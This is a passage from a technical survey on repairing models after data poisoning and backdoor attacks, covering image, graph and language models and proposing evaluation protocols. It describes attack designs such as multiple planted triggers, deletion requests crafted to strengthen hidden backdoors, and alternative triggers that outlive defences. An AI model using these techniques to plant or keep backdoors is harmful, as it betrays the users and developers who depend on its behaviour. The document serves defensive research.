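The main manipulations were label swaps between two classes and false links between items of two classes. In one experiment on a network of computer science co-authors, Cognac raised accuracy on new items in the affected classes from 44.3% to 79.3%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by 7.5 points. A model trained on fully corrected data reached 90.1% on the affected classes, so Cognac recovered about 76% of the accuracy lost to the manipulation. The drop on the other classes was smaller when averaged over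 the different fractions of bad items identified, at 1.4 points for false links and 0.4 for swapped labels on this network. Existing graph unlearning methods mostly failed to repair the models, even when given every bad item.

Cognac relies on linked items in a graph usually belonging to the same class, so an item's neighbours contain evidence about its correct label. Photographs don't offer this advantage. Kolipaka et al. leave graphs whose linked items don't usually share a class to future work.

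### Finding the poison from one mistake

*Δ-Influence*, also from 2024, tackles an earlier step, which is to trace one misclassified input back to the training samples responsible. The search by Li and colleagues builds on influence functions, which estimate how much a training sample $z_{tr}$ affected the loss on a test input $z_{te}$:

$$\text{Infl}(z_{tr},z_{te})=-\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_{te})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_{tr})$$

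$H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The scores alone are unreliable in deep networks, so Li and colleagues measure how the scores change after they blur, rotate or recolour the misclassified image and pair it with a random label. The influence of poisoned samples almost always drops, because the altered image no longer fits the false rule, while the influence of clean samples changes in no consistent way. The method flags a training sample if its influence drops sharply under nearly all the alterations.

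The experiments tested three attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a patch backdoor, a faint trigger spread over the whole image, and a targeted attack with correctly labelled poisons. After the model was retrained without the flagged samples, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. The best competing detection methods achieved this in three.

The method flags many clean images. For the CIFAR-10 patch backdoor, it found 99% of the 500 poisoned images, but only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it also discarded roughly 2,300 clean ones. Retraining and fine-tuning still removed the attacks with little loss of accuracy. SCRUB and SSD removed them too, but the models lost considerable accuracy.

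In the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the search found only 19.4% of the poisons, yet retraining without them stopped the attack completely. After retraining without the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. The identified fraction, α, treats all poisons as equally harmful, which is reasonable when every poisoned image carries the same patch. Here, a developer could repair the model with α = 0.194 or fail to repair it with α = 0.806, depending on which poisons they had found.

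### Which scores can be compared?

The table lists the newest methods first.

| Method | Manipulation | α | Data needed | Repair measure and result | Accuracy elsewhere | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELOAD, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* | Backdoor, 100 images | 0.1 to 1 | Remaining data and a stored gradient or the deletion set | Accuracy on manipulated samples, high at every α | Not in the main corrective results | Clean retraining |
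| CUTS, Mozafari and colleagues | False labels; backdoor | Does not apply | New images, corrupted on purpose | False labels: test accuracy. Backdoor: attack success rate | Combined with attack success: 90.3, against 94.5 for the reference | Trained on clean samples only |
| REM, Schoepf and colleagues | Random false labels; interclass confusion; backdoor | Average of 0.1 to 1 | Training data and deletion set | Accuracy on manipulated training images, 35.3% to 81.2% at half width | Up 0.6 points | None for the averages |
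| Cognac, Kolipaka et al. | Swapped labels; false links | 0.05 to 1 | Graph and deletion set | Corrected accuracy on new items, 44.3% to 79.3% in one experiment | Down 7.5 points in that experiment | Trained on corrected data |
| Potion, Schoepf and colleagues | Backdoor | Average of 0.1 to 1 | Training data and deletion set | Corrected accuracy on new images, 93.7% of the reference | Down 1.41 points | Clean retraining |
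| Δ-Influence, Li and colleagues | Two backdoors; targeted attack | 0.19 to 1, depending on the search | Training data and one misclassified input | Attack success rate, below 5% in all six cases | Nearly unchanged | None for repair |

Potion's 93.7, the 90.3 for CUTS and REM's 81.2 can't be ranked because they measure different things. Potion's score can be compared directly with those of SSD and retraining in the same paper, which tested all three methods on the same backdoors, networks and test images. Cognac's scores use the same definitions of corrected and retained accuracy, but the numbers can't be compared with Potion's because Cognac was tested on graph data and against a reference model trained on corrected labels.

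The score for CUTS multiplies accuracy on ordinary images by the share of attacks that fail:

$$\text{score}=\text{ordinary accuracy}\times\frac{100-\text{attack success rate}}{100}$$

This score is low for a model that has stopped working. When Mozafari and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and gave Potion the newly corrupted images to work from, it cut attack success to 0.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 10.5%, so the score was about 10. Like attack success rate, though, the score ignores wrong labels other than the attacker's target. A model with 98% ordinary accuracy could therefore score 98 while giving every patched image one of those wrong labels. There is some evidence that CUTS restores the correct labels, because plots of CLIP's internal features show patched images moving back towards their true classes, but the plots don't show what share of those images the model labels correctly.

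Attack success rates aren't always comparable with each other either. Li and colleagues measure theirs on new inputs, while Mozafari and colleagues use the patched images from the training data. For a fixed patch, this probably makes little difference.

The measures of retained accuracy also differ. REM's test accuracy covers all ten classes, including the two confused ones, so gains from a successful repair can offset losses on the other classes in that score. The test accuracy reported for CUTS under random label noise is the repair score, as with indiscriminate poisoning, and there is no separate measure of retained accuracy.

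### Does any method repair both kinds of damage?

REM comes closest for image classifiers. Schoepf and colleagues used the same settings for backdoors, interclass confusion and random false labels, and saw no sudden breakdown at any fraction of the manipulated data identified. But they report the results for each manipulation mainly as heatmaps, and they measured them with half-width networks on manipulated training images. The test REM passed is also easier than the one SSD failed, in which half of the cats and dogs have swapped labels.

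RELOAD makes a broader claim, that its method works in all the paper's corrective cases when the developer has found less than 80% of the bad data. The claim would be more convincing if another group repeated the experiments without correcting the identified samples. Bad Teacher also beat RELOAD on CIFAR-100 poisoning, though it needed much more computation.

CUTS handles both backdoors and false labels, but only if the developer knows which one the model has. For a known patch backdoor and a small deletion set, Potion has the best direct evidence of repair on new images. If the developer has only a set of suspicious samples and doesn't know what they did to the model, REM is the more cautious choice, because Potion can nearly halve ordinary accuracy when the damage isn't a backdoor.

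## What should a new evaluation protocol require, and would it work for language models?

Most tests of repair use one manipulation at a time, an attacker who does not plan for unlearning, and a deletion set chosen at random from the manipulated samples, with no clean samples in it. Existing methods failed these tests in 2024, but some later methods pass, so a new protocol needs conditions closer to a real incident.

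### Several kinds of damage, sometimes in one model

SSD and Potion would both have passed a benchmark that used only white patches, although both do badly when the damage comes from false labels. A protocol should therefore include manipulations that have little in common, such as a patch, a pattern over the whole image, swapped labels, and correctly labelled poisons aimed at one input. It should test each method on all of them with the same settings, because the developer may not know which kind of damage her model has.

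Some models should contain several manipulations at once, because a test with a single backdoor may make removal look easier than it is. In experiments on agents built on large language models (LLMs), *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning erased a backdoor about 56% of the time when it was the only one, but in only 28 of 78 cases (36%) when two to four had been planted together. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 78 cases reuse at most 37 backdoors and all the training followed one schedule.

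### Finding only one of two triggers

A biased deletion set can mislead an evaluator. Suppose an attacker adds a white patch to 250 images and a black patch to another 250, and labels all 500 "aeroplane". The developer finds half of them (α = 0.5) and retrains without that half. The table shows invented scores for two ways of finding that half, based on the assumptions that 125 missed images keep a backdoor working, in line with the benchmark, and that clean retraining scores 88%.

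| Images found | White missed | Black missed | Accuracy, white patch | Accuracy, black patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 125 | 125 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All the white, none of the black | 0 | 250 | 88% | 10% | 49% |

If the evaluator knows only about the white patch, she will report a full repair in the second case, where half of the poison was found. But the attacker can still use the black patch on any image. The average of 49% is misleading too, since he will choose the trigger that works. A report should give corrected accuracy for each trigger and highlight the lowest.

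Removing one trigger sometimes removes others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied language models that each contained eight backdoors. They removed one at a time by training the model on ordinary text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But two triggers that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may have learned to ignore word groups of that form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of trigger may behave differently.

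Biased deletion sets are probably common in practice. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of methods for mislabelled data, defines the deletion set as the samples that a filter identifies as noisy. A filter that selects high-loss samples, for example, will miss the false labels that the model has learned best. A protocol should therefore compare random deletion sets with sets of the same size that come from a single source or from a real detector.

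### Clean samples and hostile requests

Real detectors also flag clean samples. The deletion set is then no longer a subset of the manipulated set, and its relative size stops being a useful measure of what the developer has found. In one Δ-Influence experiment, the search flagged about 2,800 images when only 500 were poisoned, which would give an α of 5.6. An evaluator needs two numbers instead:

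$$\text{recall}=\frac{|S_f\cap S_m|}{|S_m|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|S_f\cap S_m|}{|S_f|}$$

Recall is the share of the bad data that the developer found, and precision is the share of her deletion set that is actually bad. In that experiment, recall was 99% and precision was 17.6%. The evaluator can plot corrected accuracy against recall, with a separate curve for each of several levels of precision.

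An attacker may even choose the clean samples. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) reports that malicious requests to delete 20 samples could lower accuracy on the remaining data by about 90%, even when the attacker had designed the requests for a different unlearning algorithm. The algorithms were closely related versions of gradient ascent, so the result may not extend to methods such as SSD.

Some of the test deletion sets should come from an attacker, because a deletion request can itself be part of an attack. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, the attacker plants a weak, unnoticeable backdoor and then requests the deletion of clean samples whose removal strengthens it. Inspecting these samples reveals nothing wrong, whereas the attacker in *Hidden Poison* had altered the samples he asked the developer to delete. A developer who acts on tip-offs or user reports takes a similar risk.

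Goel and colleagues also call for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the unlearning method when designing the manipulation. Benchmark organisers could publish each method's code and settings, then let another team design a manipulation within a fixed budget of samples and compute. The method's inventors would not be allowed to change its settings afterwards. The second team should also search for new triggers after unlearning. Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing.

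### A report that others can reproduce

The table lists what another group would need in order to check a claim of repair.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Manipulations | Type, number of samples, and code that recreates them, alone and in combination |
| Deletion sets | How the experimenter chose them, with recall and precision |
| Reference models | The damaged model, retraining without the deletion set, and clean retraining, all on the same test inputs |
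| Repair | Corrected accuracy for each trigger or class, and attack success rate where there is an attacker's label |
| Other abilities | Retained accuracy, with the boundary of the affected domain |
| Identified fraction | Full curves from a handful of samples up to α = 1, with one setting fixed throughout |
| Tuning | The selection rule, the labels it used, and the number of settings tried |
| Variation | The score from every random seed |
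| Compute | Time for unlearning and for tuning, beside retraining on the same hardware |
| Privacy audit | A separate result, if the developer also has a duty to delete |

Readers can interpret the curves by comparing them with the three reference models. The damaged model and clean retraining give two horizontal lines, and retraining without the deletion set usually rises from the first line towards the second as α grows. A method above that rising curve achieves more than discarding the known bad samples can. If a method only matches the curve, it saves time but does not solve the problem of missed samples.

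Clean retraining may cost too much for a large model. In such cases, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) recommends using the best available substitute and stating what it fails to approximate. The paper suggests a smaller retraining study, or the strongest checkpoint from before the unwanted data entered training. For repair, the checkpoint must predate all of the bad data, including the part nobody has found.

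The tuning rule must use only information a developer would have. This can include correct labels for the deletion set, if the report counts the expense and effort of obtaining them. Labels for hidden test inputs must be excluded, because using them would mean tuning the method on the test itself.

Seeds should vary which samples the attacker manipulates, which of them the developer finds, and the randomness in training. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 12 points with three runs and 4 points with ten. Researchers should also state which type of variation they report. For retained accuracy, Goel and colleagues give a standard deviation over the ten identified fractions, which measures sensitivity to α rather than the effect of chance.

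The protocol should report the privacy audit separately from the repair test, because an average would hide which test a model failed. A model that passes only the audit and a model that passes only the repair test could both average 50 out of 100, but the developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

### What would a guarantee of repair say?

However many attacks a benchmark includes, it can't cover the ones nobody has thought of. Goel and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could come with guarantees on corrected and retained accuracy. One possible form is

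$$\Pr\left[\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(h)\ge \text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(h_{clean})-\gamma\right]\ge 1-\eta$$

with a matching inequality for retained accuracy. It would hold for every manipulation in a stated class and for any random deletion set of at least $k$ bad samples. With γ = 2 points and η = 1%, for example, the repaired model would come within 2 points of clean retraining in at least 99% of cases.

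A guarantee of retrain indistinguishability is different from a guarantee of corrected accuracy. If the developer has missed some poison, a method could be perfectly indistinguishable from retraining and still leave corrected accuracy at 10%. A method could also meet the accuracy guarantee while leaving every deleted image recognisable as training data.

A guarantee of repair may be impossible when the deletion set is small and the manipulation well hidden. Suppose all the mislabelled lymph node scans the developer has found have both a white patch and a faint blue tint. The attacker may have added the patch, while the tint comes from a scanner at a hospital whose labels are correct, or the attacker may have added the tint, while the patch is a harmless sticker. The training set and deletion set can be identical in the two cases, and so can the damaged model, because it was trained on the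 same data. Any unlearning method will therefore treat the two cases alike. But the correct labels for the remaining tinted scans differ between them, so no method can be right in both.

More samples help to separate the two explanations. If the attacker added the patch and 5% of the bad scans lack the tint, the chance that ten random bad scans all have it is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. With 100 scans it is 0.6%. But in high-dimensional data there are many possible explanations. If $N$ wrong ones each fit 95% of the bad samples, the expected number that fit all $k$ known samples is

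$$N\times 0.95^{k}$$

This falls below one when $k$ exceeds about $\ln N/0.051$. If the candidates are the 1,024 pixel positions of a CIFAR-10 image, the developer needs about 135 samples. If they are all subsets of the image's 3,072 numbers, she needs about 41,500, far more than the 500 poisoned images in the benchmark.

This simplifies a learning-theory argument that Goel and colleagues cite about using known bad samples to detect the others. They say only that such detection "may well be impossible" under realistic conditions. When the labels are false, though, repair can't be much easier than detection. A fully repaired model wouldn't predict the false labels on the missed samples, so the developer could find those samples by checking where the model's predictions differ from the labels.

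The argument applies to the worst case, but SSD needed only 50 known images to remove a fixed white patch. A useful guarantee would therefore have to specify the manipulations it covers, such as all patches below a certain size.

### What is the correct answer to a triggered prompt?

A patched photograph of a dog has one correct label, but a request for a short story has countless good answers. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, offer a definition of repair that needs no labels. If $x$ is a prompt and $\tau(x)$ is the same prompt with the trigger inserted, they want

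$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)$$

where $\theta$ is the damaged model and $\theta'$ the repaired one. The repaired model should respond to the triggered prompt as the damaged model responds without the trigger. The affected domain then consists of all prompts that contain the trigger.

This definition suits a stealthy backdoor, which leaves ordinary answers intact, but not poison that also damages ordinary answers, because the damaged model is then a bad reference. The definition also assumes that the trigger has no meaning of its own. If the trigger is the word "Disney", a good answer to a question about Disney films should take the word into account.

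Some tasks have answers that an evaluator can check. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. The trigger makes the model agree. If the model answers "Cusco" after an attempted repair, the attack has failed by the paper's measure, but only "Lima" counts towards corrected accuracy. The evaluator can also check code by running it. Kim and colleagues use the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP to check that general ability has survived. Running these benchmarks with the trigger in every prompt would measure repair as well.

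For free text, the evaluator can use another language model as a judge. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) does this because human judgements are costly and often subjective. For prompts without a trigger, the judge checks whether the response correctly follows the instruction. Applying the same check to triggered prompts would give a form of corrected accuracy.

The judge could also compare the repaired model's answers to the same prompt with and without the trigger, shown in random order. After a full repair, the judge should prefer each about half the time. Equally bad answers would also produce an even split, so the evaluator must check the quality of the answers given without the trigger. People should review a sample of the judge's decisions.

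Bouger and colleagues insert a trigger into a web text and check whether the model produces the attacker's behaviour. Since the original text continues beyond that point, an evaluator could also compare the probability the model assigns to the real continuation with and without the trigger, which doesn't require a judge. If the two values are close for most texts, the trigger has little effect on the model's predictions.

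### Few studies measure restored behaviour

Recent work on removing backdoors from language models mostly reports attack success on triggered prompts and general quality on ordinary prompts. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports both, with attack success between about 3% and 6% after removal. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality score on ordinary prompts went from 3.57 to 3.56. Neither result shows whether the models give good answers to triggered prompts after removal.

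Kim and colleagues come close to measuring this. Their method, NEEDLE, finds the direction in the model's internal activations that separates triggered from ordinary responses, then edits the weights so that the edited layers no longer add anything in that direction. In tests on two 4-billion-parameter models, average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% for Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% for Qwen. They also measure how much the edit changed the model's word probabilities, but on clean prompts. The same calculation on triggered prompts would test the other half of their definition. A plot shows that the activations for triggered prompts move back among those for ordinary ones, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that the answers are good.

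Their results also show that retained accuracy is too narrow a measure for a chat model. In one experiment on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction alone barely reduced general ability but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points, because that direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Protecting the refusal directions reduced the increase to about 6 points. A report on a language model should therefore include refusals among the abilities that unlearning must preserve.

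When a backdoor disables refusals, the attack success rate is enough to calculate corrected accuracy. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the model fails to refuse a harmful request that contains the trigger. Refusing is the correct behaviour, so corrected accuracy is 100% minus the attack success rate. A model that refuses everything would also score perfectly, so the paper's separate test of helpfulness is essential.

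*Critical-CoT* (2026) gives the clearest direct measurement. It fine-tunes models to resist backdoors that corrupt their reasoning, and reports accuracy on questions that contain the trigger. That accuracy rose from below 10% to over 90% for GPT-OSS and Qwen3, but only to over 40% for LLaMA-2. Accuracy on clean questions fell by 1 to 2 points. All three models were accurate on clean questions before the defence, so LLaMA-2's low accuracy on triggered questions suggests that much of its damage probably remained. The fine-tuned models also learn to identify suspicious prompts, so the gain doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone from the weights.

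Attack success is hard to define when a backdoor has no fixed target output, as with those that cause biased recommendations or false statements. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) found that removal methods did poorly against these backdoors. A sound answer may also recommend the attacker's favoured product, so the evaluator has to compare how often the model recommends it with and without the trigger, and aim for equal rates rather than zero.

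### Does poisoning test whether training influence has gone?

Yoon and colleagues, whose position paper recommends poisoning tests for language models, object to benchmarks that give a model credit for not producing the deleted answer. Such a model may only have learned to refuse. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. After unlearning, the model may refuse to answer those questions but keep the skill it gained from the solutions. Yoon and colleagues call this skill a derived capability and argue that an evaluation must test for it on new problems.

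A backdoor is also a derived capability, because the attacker wants to change how the model responds to new inputs rather than make it memorise text. If unlearning matched retraining without the poison, the backdoor would disappear. Yoon and colleagues rely on experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the backdoor often survived unlearning, including in GPT-2. A surviving backdoor is strong evidence that the poison still influences the model, provided a model trained without the poison does not respond to the trigger in the same way.

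The reverse inference, that the backdoor is gone because its trigger no longer works, is much weaker. A method can suppress the response to one trigger just as it can suppress one answer, and the alternative triggers of Abad and colleagues show that a backdoor may remain after its original trigger stops working. Yoon and colleagues therefore also recommend recovery tests, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model and a retrained reference on harmless data. If the backdoor returns only in the unlearned model, unlearning had not fully removed its influence.

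The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that a meaningful defence against backdoors requires "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the deleted data, and that none of the methods reviewed reliably achieves it. That standard may be stricter than some developers need. Correct answers across a wide range of triggers may be enough if users can only send prompts to a model, but recovery tests matter much more if anyone can download and fine-tune it.

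Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a retrained model may not be what people want, because it may still give a "forgotten" answer when the same information appears elsewhere in the training data. They reply that a correctly unlearned model should then give that answer too, since it can learn the answer from data the developer is entitled to use.

That is reasonable for facts in authorised documents. But by the same reasoning, a model should keep its backdoor if the poisoned data that the developer missed is still enough to produce it. A test of repair should therefore compare the model with one retrained only on clean data.
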